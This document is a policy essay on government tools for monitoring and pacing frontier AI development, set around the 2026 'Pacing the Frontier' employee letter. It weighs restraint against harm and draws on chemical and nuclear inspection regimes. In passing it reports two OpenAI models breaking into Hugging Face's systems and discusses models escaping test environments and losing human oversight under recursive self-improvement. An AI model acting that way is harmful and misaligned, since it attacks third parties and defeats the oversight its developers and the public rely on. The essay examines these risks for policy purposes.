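# Limited government tools for overseeing and pacing frontier AI development

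## The request for government tools, and the terms of the debate

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether released or used only in-house. Few companies can afford to train such models. These frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, are mostly American and compete fiercely. Their technology is dual-use, meaning it has civilian uses and uses that can cause grave harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can repair them can find the same flaws for a thief. During 2026, the US government came under growing pressure to acquire tools for monitoring frontier developers and, if necessary, slowing them down. In July, more than a thousand of the developers' own employees added their names to the request for such tools.

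### From training run to release

A frontier model begins with a training run, in which engineers train a neural network on an enormous collection of text, code and images. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. The network predicts what comes next in the data, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This stage, called pretraining, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and takes up a large part of a developer's compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the company teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It uses worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure strengthens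 whatever succeeded. Staff test versions of the model for skill and danger throughout the process.

Release is the last stage, and it is sometimes only partial. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a small group of partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and extended access to another 150 organisations in June. Some models never reach the public. But a developer can use a model inside the company long before releasing it, a practice called internal deployment, and the most consequential internal use is now AI research itself. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in July that models do more of his team's work every month, from code optimisation to the design and analysis of experiments, in a comment preserved by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic had disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote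 more than 80% of the company's code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Automated AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems. If each model helps build a better successor, the loop is called recursive self-improvement, or full recursive self-improvement when no human takes part. An unreleased model can therefore speed up AI progress before customers know it exists.

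Outsiders see little of how frontier AI is developed. Companies keep model weights on servers they control, and the public sees most test results only if the companies publish them. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that one of them was an "internal-only research prototype" never meant for release. Without the break-in, the public might never have learned that the prototype existed. After the November elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who favours a slowdown, listed questions he thought Congress should make company staff answer under oath. Several were basic: which models the three largest developers are training now, how much compute they are using, and whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to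 publish.

A coalition of advocacy groups put the point more strongly in a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The signers said that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into what the models can do. That goes a little far, because a California law in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States*. But a government can't learn much from either about a model still in training, since a framework describes how a company intends to handle risks and an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong.

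### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of about 150 words. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. The signers asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to start pacing.

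Their case rests on the leading companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody can say how much that would speed up progress, and capabilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, so society may need more time. Yet no company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would carry on. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma: each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, though all might be safer if all held back. The companies are therefore turning to government. According to Nolan, they want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold every developer to the same rules at the same time.

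The copy of the list that akrolsmir made on the first day shows 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. By 12 August, a columnist for Deseret News (2026) counted 1,376. Nearly half of the first-day signers worked at Anthropic. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a tally that put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These percentages are approximate because the headcounts came from LinkedIn. The list is therefore not a representative sample of the industry, but it includes several senior figures, among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. SpaceX, home of the developer xAI, was conspicuously absent.

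Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording. The request therefore comes partly from firms that any resulting rules would bind, and critics suspected hype or regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit the firms they govern. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed the letter, replied that every signer he knows is sincere. This answers the charge of hype better than the charge of capture, because sincere employees can still ask for a rule that happens to burden their employer's smaller rivals most.

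The letter contains no list of tools, no test for when to use them and no indication of who would decide. Lauren Deason, who works on evaluations at Meta, signed but noted that people would need "much more clarity" about what pacing means. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was unsure whether automated AI research is the right thing, or the only thing, to pace, and hoped that the tools "will not be expansive or excessive". John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation at once.

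The vagueness helped people with such different views sign the same text, and thezvi thinks it was deliberate and wise. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, sees a drawback. He thinks the public can take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while many signers have in mind machines that displace humanity. He also doubts that security measures or oversight would achieve anything once recursive self-improvement is properly under way, in which case the tools the signers asked for would not be enough.

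### Understanding, being able to slow, and slowing

Arguments over the letter often run together three aims that call for different powers.

To understand AI development, a government needs to know which models are in training, what they can do and how their makers use them internally. It can require reports, test models itself, and rely on embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department does the government's testing. None of these measures by itself stops a company from doing anything. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start with transparency about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because he believes democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers lack the facts. He added that transparency alone would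 not solve an international race.

To be able to slow development, a government also needs legal authority, a way to measure the pace, a way to check compliance and, since developers in other countries are racing too, an understanding with other governments. Officials can prepare much of this in advance. A law can contain a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that brings a restriction into force. It can also impose a waiting period, a set time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei, whose company such a rule would bind, suggested a possible 60 to 90 days in an outline for legislation on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

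Slowing development means using such powers, which requires a judgement that the danger outweighs the disadvantages of delay. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote in her comment on the letter that building the capacity is a separate decision from whether or when to use it. She thinks using it should require rigorous evidence and broad international consensus. Licensing, which forbids an activity until an authority approves it, does not fit this distinction neatly, because it can delay every model it covers whether or not anyone has judged that model dangerous.

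Public discussion soon blurred the distinction between asking for a slowdown and asking for the ability to slow down. The Deseret News columnist described the signers as making a very simple request to slow development until humans can ensure control of the models. This is wrong about the text, though it fairly describes the views of some signers. David Clyde of OpenAI wrote that every path without a near-future negotiated slowdown frightens him. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, by contrast, does not think the present pace is dangerous and only wants the option to slow down.

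A more serious objection to separating the aims is that governments tend to use a capacity once it exists. A regulator with power to halt a training run influences companies before it issues any order, and a later government may use the power for purposes its designers never intended. The risk is real, but it is a reason to build limits into the tools at the start. It does not show that a government without prepared tools will hold back, and the events of 2026 suggest that it will not.

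### Too little capacity, and too much

Export controls let a government require permission before goods, software or technical information reach foreign countries or persons. In June the Trump administration used them in a way that led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of another. Nolan describes two months of restriction and selective release "with few rules or transparency". The government had slowed the release of models without first building a settled way of understanding them. Outsiders could not easily judge whether it had good grounds, and an advocacy coalition asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) bases that request on the need for public oversight of the government itself.

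Governments may improvise worse policy under the stress of a crisis. Wiblin expects that after a severe enough AI disaster, voters and politicians may come to see interference with AI companies as desirable in itself, and that legislators who know little about the subject will write the rules. He concludes that people should draft good laws now. Danny Sawyer of Google is more sceptical. He expects pacing to be extremely difficult and thinks it could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a researched plan would be better than a sudden reaction to a crisis.

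Too much government capacity also carries risks. Song warned of arbitrary thresholds that miss the true risk while stifling innovation. Rules with high fixed costs favour the largest firms, which can spread the expense. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who called his own endorsement conflicted, is wary of how any government might use technology this powerful. Badly aimed rules can also defeat their purpose. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI pointed out that if rules cover only public models, developers may keep their most advanced systems private, where few people can use them and no independent body can examine them.

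Delaying AI development also carries economic and strategic risks. Axios linked roughly 40% of the US stock market to the AI boom, and American policymakers fear that China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone. Those who want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, think these risks are small compared with the danger. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to Amodei's outline by calling for a law against AI "too powerful for humans to control". The two camps disagree mainly about how likely catastrophe is and how soon it might come. A government that doesn't know what is happening inside AI developers is poorly placed to judge which camp is right, so the case for helping it find out is stronger than the case for any particular way of slowing development.

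### US policy in December 2026

President Trump opposes binding AI rules, arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). His administration relies on voluntary arrangements, although Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*) regard its handling of new models as effectively approval before release. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Democrats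 take control of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and three serious bills on frontier AI are in circulation. The new majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas at once, but it needs 60 Senate votes to pass most laws. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so at least eleven Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join a united Democratic party. The binding rules come from the states. California's law is in force, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

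## How to judge whether a tool is excessive

The employees' letter didn't say what would make a tool excessive. In a report on the letter, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, proposed five criteria for anything a government does now, while nobody knows how dangerous automated AI research will be. The criteria are a good way to screen tools, but they don't establish how much restraint a known danger would justify. To decide that, a government has to compare the losses restraint would cause with the harm it would probably prevent.

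### Five criteria

By the institute's criteria, a measure should:

1. aim only at AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risk proves small;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries;
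5. avoid setting up a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Fist, Khan and colleagues call such measures low-regret in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report. They say they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, so they looked for steps that would make sense either way.

A ban on new data centres is poorly targeted because the buildings that train frontier models also run the models that people already use in medicine, science and business. The institute objects that a ban would take computing power away from those uses too. When it wrote, fourteen states were considering moratoriums and New York had paused permits for the largest new sites. A rule that covered only research loops in which no human takes part would be well targeted. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that superintelligence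 is near, considers full recursive self-improvement a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds. A regulator would still have to define when humans have stopped taking part.

Incident reporting does little to slow the spread of AI, because a developer can keep serving its customers after reporting a serious failure to the government. Requiring a model to be certified free of risk before release would slow that spread a great deal. In *Shaping the AI Revolution*, Mittelsteadt (2024) considers such certification impossible, given the limits of laboratory testing, and expects the attempt to deter investment. He also argues that wide use helps safety, because people discover a technology's limits and dangers by using it. This argument holds for most faults, but less well for those that could cause a catastrophe the first time they appear.

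Screening orders for synthetic DNA is worth having even if the risk from AI proves small. Companies that make DNA to order would check their customers and the sequences they request, which guards against engineered pathogens whether or not an AI model helped design them. By contrast, if automated research turns out to be harmless, a fixed delay for every new frontier model will have made the public wait for better medicines and software for no benefit.

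Limits that bind only American developers may penalise caution, since the institute expects them to put US companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. Research into verification avoids this problem. It aims to let rivals check how each other's chips are being used without exposing trade secrets, so that a careful developer need not rely on a competitor's word. Barely 50 people worldwide work in the field, even by what the institute calls optimistic measures.

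Open-ended emergency powers are the tools most clearly prone to misuse. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* describes state laws that were written for floods and enemy attacks but cover almost any man-made threat to life or property. Many let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property once an emergency is declared. Expanding CAISI is less dangerous. The Institute for Progress would give it 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. The powers it proposes for CAISI do not include a veto over any model, but they do include advising on export controls, so CAISI's findings could still influence restrictions that other officials impose.

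The criteria leave room for judgement. The institute's list of 23 measures includes tighter controls on chip sales to China, which are meant to hold back AI there, so by "diffusion" it evidently means diffusion at home and among allies. A measure can also fail one criterion without being excessive. The institute wrote the criteria for a period of preparation, and accepts that the trade-offs would be very different if automated research did bring serious risks.

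### Weighing restraint against harm

Suppose a model will cause grave harm with probability p unless someone intervenes. Let H be the size of the harm, r the share of it that restraint would avert, and C the cost of restraint, including benefits that arrive late or never. On average, restraint saves p × r × H. A government should therefore restrain the model when

p × r × H > C.

In a hypothetical case, p is 5%, r is 0.3, H is 1,000 and C is 20, with harm and cost in the same unit. Then p × r × H is 15, which is less than C, so a government with no other information should not restrain the model. It could also inspect the model first and restrain it only if the inspectors find danger.

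| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never restrain | 0.05 × 1,000 | 50 |
| Always restrain | 20 + 0.05 × 0.7 × 1,000 | 55 |
| Restrain only if a perfect inspection finds danger | 0.05 × (20 + 0.7 × 1,000) | 36 |

In 95 cases out of 100, the inspectors find nothing and the government imposes no restraint. In the other five, it imposes restraint at a cost of 20 and averts 300 of the harm. This lowers the expected cost from 50 to 36, so the government should skip the inspection if it costs more than 14.

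The gain comes entirely from treating dangerous and harmless models differently. A government that can inspect models but cannot restrain them still faces an expected loss of 50, unless the developer voluntarily acts on the findings. So the argument for gathering information also supports having some legal authority ready, though not using it yet.

An inspection is most valuable when the decision is close. With the other numbers unchanged, restraint breaks even when the probability of danger is about 6.7%, and a perfect inspection is then worth nearly 19. At 0.1% it is worth less than 0.3, because the model is so unlikely to be dangerous. At 50% it is worth 10, because the government would restrain the model without an inspection, and the only benefit is avoiding restraint if the model turns out to be safe. The government should therefore gather information first when it could change the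 decision and there is time to wait for it.

### Where the rule gives poor guidance

Nobody knows p. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at around 10%. The article's writer finds the argument vague and tells readers to keep saving for retirement. With the invented values for r, H and C, a probability of 10% favours restraint and 1% does not, so people on either side can choose a value of p that supports the conclusion they started with. Narayanan and Kapoor titled a 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the pathways to catastrophe, and the assumptions behind each estimate, before trusting a precise-looking figure. That advice is sound, though its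 writers claim no expertise in AI.

Some of the disagreement is about facts that a government could collect. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sets out the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, studied Anthropic's unpublished data and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in the company's progress. The writer Ramez Naam looked at data from OpenAI and concluded that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Both findings depend on what individual companies chose to measure and share. Better records would rule out some of the scenarios behind high and low estimates of the probability of catastrophe, though they would not reveal the probability itself.

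Real inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. The inspection is then worth 9.3 instead of 14. If they catch only 50% and wrongly flag 20%, it is worth 3.2. Officials who trust a weak test too much may also relax other precautions, and these figures don't include that loss.

Irreversible harm is a deeper problem for the formula, which treats a 5% chance of losing 1,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 50. That is reasonable only if society survives and can rebuild. Some scholars argue that a harm such as extinction is effectively infinite, so even a small chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock (2026) accept this logic in *Radical Optionality* but doubt that it has clear implications for AI. Powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so restricting it may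 also risk infinite harm. Restraint in democracies might also only leave the research to authoritarian states, in which case r could be close to zero.

The reply removes the infinities but not the problem of timing. Waiting for an inspection is safe only if the harm won't happen in the meantime. When a developer already uses a model to build its successor, inspection results that arrive a month later may describe a model that no longer matters.

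### Building capacity early

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate well later. They see a real possibility that within ten years AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will do, but a dual-use technology of that importance will need some government oversight. Recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is plain will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

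They would begin with reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, model testing, better security and a lot of hiring. The burden on companies could be small. By their account, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. This doesn't count the work of preparing the email, but a developer that already tests its models has done most of that work.

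Winter and Bullock oppose detailed rules at this stage because governments predict technology badly. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made it largely obsolete. They think the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better. Two hand-picked cases are weak evidence, but anyone who wants detailed rules now still has to explain why governments would predict AI better than they predicted earlier technologies.

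The proposal is radical because it would have governments spend almost unlimited money and political capital, on the ground that even a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify this many times over. This is the formula with an enormous H, and on its own it would justify almost any restraint as well as almost any spending. The proposal avoids that conclusion by also giving enormous weight to lost innovation. The argument therefore supports spending on staff and testing much better than it supports measures that slow development.

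They also address the worry that regulators who are given new tools will find unnecessary uses for them. They propose oversight by elected officials, and they leave wider emergency powers off their list because governments could abuse them. Such oversight offers less protection when the elected officials themselves want to use the tools excessively, though a staff of competent evaluators is hard to turn against a company.

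### Resilience before restriction

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor would put the effort elsewhere. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were not a separate species to be contained. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in May 2026, applies the idea to risk.

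They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and in need of stronger justification, the more of these three features it has: it restricts activity because of harms that people anticipate but have not yet seen, it burdens companies that make a tool instead of the people who misuse it, and it relies on emergency declarations or executive orders instead of normal lawmaking. The use of export controls against Anthropic's models a month later arguably had all three.

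Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly that restriction gains little time. Nuclear non-proliferation was expensive but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The basic techniques are public knowledge, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of widely available ones. To hold dangerous capabilities back for longer, a government would have to restrict models whose weights anyone can download, and then paid access to capable models. Each new generation would create pressure for further controls. They therefore ask anyone who proposes extraordinary measures to state in advance where they would stop.

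They would spend the months on resilience, which means making society harder to harm. Resilience reduces H in the formula whichever company or country built the model, and it also helps against attackers who don't use AI. The Institute for Progress, which also wants more resilience, similarly argues that Anthropic's Mythos need not have prompted government restrictions if computer systems had been secure and defenders had been able to patch new flaws quickly.

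Biology is a harder case for this approach. According to the institute, attackers mostly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and equipment, which take longer to build. Defences may therefore fall behind when they matter most. A delay of a few months would have some value if defenders used it to prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders that time.

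Resilience also works better against misuse than against a developer losing control of its own research. On the second risk, Narayanan is closer to the letter's signers than his scepticism suggests. He thinks humans can stay in charge as long as they oversee the research process at enough points, but that this could fail under full recursive self-improvement. Someone who expects gradual progress can therefore still support a narrow rule against removing humans from the loop.

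### Relying on the laws that exist

Others doubt that AI needs special rules at all. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models attacked in July. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says We Doesn't Need* (2026), he said that the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and mainly needs enforcing and adapting. His view carries weight because his company was the victim, but he also has a stake, since Hugging Face hosts open models that new rules might restrict.

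Judge Glock of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, prefers tort law, under which people sue those who harm them. Townhall's *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (2026) gives his argument that an AI company has a strong reason to prevent its model from bringing down a power plant if it knows it will have to pay for the damage. Regulators then don't have to guess beforehand which models are dangerous. Tort law would do well on misuse of power and on the spread of AI, since it creates no new authority and leaves harmless models alone.

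But as Glock's own account of the Hugging Face incident shows, a tort case requires actual damages, so a company can have an alarming near miss and owe nothing. Courts can also do little when the harm exceeds the company's assets or when nobody is left to sue.

The existing-law case also has supporters on the left, who draw different conclusions from it. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout accuses AI companies of trying to escape laws that already bind them by asking for their own regulator, immunity from collusion laws and an end to state rules. Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, agrees in *Slippery slop* that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law apply to AI companies. She wants enforcers to act at once, but also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision.

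Governments can also stretch old laws too far. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare this habit to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They cite the June export controls, a trade power that officials used to govern model releases and then relaxed through informal negotiation. They propose a new expert agency covering safety, competition and data protection. That remit goes well beyond frontier risk, so the agency would itself struggle to meet the requirement of a narrow aim. Existing law is a sensible first resort against ordinary harm, but it lets a government see almost nothing of a model still in training, and Congress designed the power it does offer at that stage for another purpose.

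### When modest tools are too weak

People who expect catastrophe object that all these proposals let development continue while the government learns. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that society limits shareholders' liability to what they invested because insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims. Nothing can compensate for an existential harm, so the writer wants licensing, independent testing before deployment and legal power to halt development. He points out that Amodei himself puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

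Some of the warnings come from inside the industry. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means making a model pursue the aims its developers intend.) If he is right, a government that spends two years building an inspectorate may finish too late. *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), written for The Progressive by a student who interviewed safety researchers, asks for authority to shut down a dangerous system the moment a crisis begins, without weeks of debate in Congress. The *open letter to ea and ai safety on decelerating ai* goes further and calls for a deliberate slowdown, which its writer considers among the most robust ways to reduce the risk.

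People in this camp know such powers are dangerous. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi concedes that any mechanism for steering AI puts some group in charge of it, and treats this as a reason to design the mechanism well. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin raises the political concern that a bill weak enough to survive a presidential veto might not be especially useful.

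The case for licensing is strongest when harm would be irreversible and tests miss dangerous models, because the formula works least well there. But licensing needs good tests as much as inspection does. An authority that can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one must either delay both or approve both. Those who favour licensing would delay both until the tests improve, and accept that the benefits will come later. Winter and Bullock would let both proceed while the government improves the tests, and accept the risk that one of the models is dangerous.

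## Inspection without prohibition: chemicals, nuclear material and aircraft

Governments have inspected useful but dangerous industries for decades. International inspectors visit chemical plants and nuclear facilities to check that the owners are doing what they say, while production continues. Aviation is stricter, since airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until regulators approve its design. All three systems have failed at least once in ways that matter for AI.

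### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons since 1997, but many of their ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. The treaty therefore lets companies make and use these ingredients, subject to reporting and inspection. Companies report to their own governments, which pass the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The British authority collects data from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

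The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sorts chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other poisons with few peaceful uses. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or protection against attack. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those it may make in bulk, such as phosgene. For Schedules 2 and 3, a company's duties depend on the amount it handles in a year.

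| Chemicals | Declaration above | Routine inspection above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 toxic chemicals (except BZ, which has lower limits) | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2 ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Thiodiglycol, for instance, is a Schedule 2 chemical used to make inks, dyes and mustard gas. An ink factory that uses 0.8 tonnes a year has nothing to declare. At 6 tonnes it must declare its location, the quantities and their purpose, but it faces no routine inspection. At 12 tonnes the OPCW can inspect it up to twice a year. The thresholds apply to each of the previous three years and to plans for the next one. A factory that used 12 tonnes in 2024 and half a tonne in 2026 is therefore still open to inspection in 2027, so its owner can't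 avoid a visit by briefly cutting back.

A UK government guide for plant operators (2016) describes a routine inspection as essentially a check on the accuracy of the declaration. Inspectors compare the declaration with the site's records and may take samples to look for listed chemicals that the company left out. They don't need to learn how the company makes its products. Under a procedure called managed access, the host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and allow samples to be tested only for the presence of listed chemicals. Inspectors may also enter a random selection of buildings instead of all of them. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to weapons. The treaty's drafters wrote these rules mainly for inspections of suspected violators, but the rules also apply to parts of routine visits.

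The whole chemical inspection system is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The OPCW (2025) set a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and approved 210 industry inspections. Each inspection therefore costs at most about €158,000, since some of the verification money pays for other work, such as checking the destruction of weapons. India (2025) wanted a return to 241 inspections a year, the normal number until a few years ago, and member states approved that number for 2027.

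Inspectors may not get the funding they need. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget in November 2026, largely because the United States hadn't paid its full dues. The OPCW had used up its €8 million reserve, and its director-general announced a pause in operations for December. An AI inspectorate that depends on politicians to approve its funding each year could lose its capacity in the same way, without anyone voting to abolish it.

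Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. To catch secret sites, the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused government may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It cannot veto the inspection, and the OPCW's executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of all council members vote against it within 12 hours. The government has up to 108 hours after the team arrives to give the team access to the site, and inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

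Yet by 2021, 24 years after the treaty took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but never asked for one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 instead of launching air strikes. Politics probably explains some of the reluctance. The accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion and may have to pay some of the cost if the council decides that it abused the right to request an inspection, and an inspection that finds nothing strengthens the accused.

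Routine inspections that start from declarations can catch errors and some diversion by companies, but they are unlikely to find a programme that a government is determined to hide. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons. After it fell in December 2024, the OPCW received information that more than 100 other sites may have been involved, a disarmament official told the Security Council (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). Inspectors and the new authorities have since found large quantities of undeclared weapons.

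Several features of the chemical system would suit AI. Reporting could start at a lower threshold than inspection, so that smaller developers would only fill in a form. Managed access could let an inspector check whether a model is running experiments on its successor, without taking away the company's code. A national regulator could also use a challenge power more readily than a foreign government can, because it would be investigating a company under its own laws rather than accusing another state. But AI has no equivalent of the chemical sample, because no test can establish whether a model is dangerous with anything like the confidence with which a laboratory can establish that sarin is present.

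### Nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the checks. Under its standard agreement with these states, the aim is to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material in good time. The IAEA defines this as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded:

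- 8 kg of plutonium;
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235;
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb.

The target time for detection depends on how soon a state could turn the material into a weapon. It is about a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

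Inspectors then keep accounts much as a bank does. They take the amount at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the answer with what they measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a store begins with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg, so it should hold 530 kg. If inspectors measure 527 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for, well below a significant quantity. Inspectors also use seals, cameras and radiation detectors to learn whether anyone has moved material between visits.

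Material accounting works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count one by one, but less well in plants that handle plutonium as liquid or powder. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error in measuring that flow comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 1994 the public learned that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside the equipment of another Japanese plant, at Tokai. Nobody had stolen it, but inspectors couldn't prove that from the accounts alone.

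The IAEA's larger failures involved material and buildings that governments had concealed. During the 1980s its inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared fuel, and after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which states provide much more information and inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples. Accounting did reveal a problem in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 contradicted the government's figure for how much plutonium it had separated. When the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and the inspectors had no means of forcing it to explain the discrepancy.

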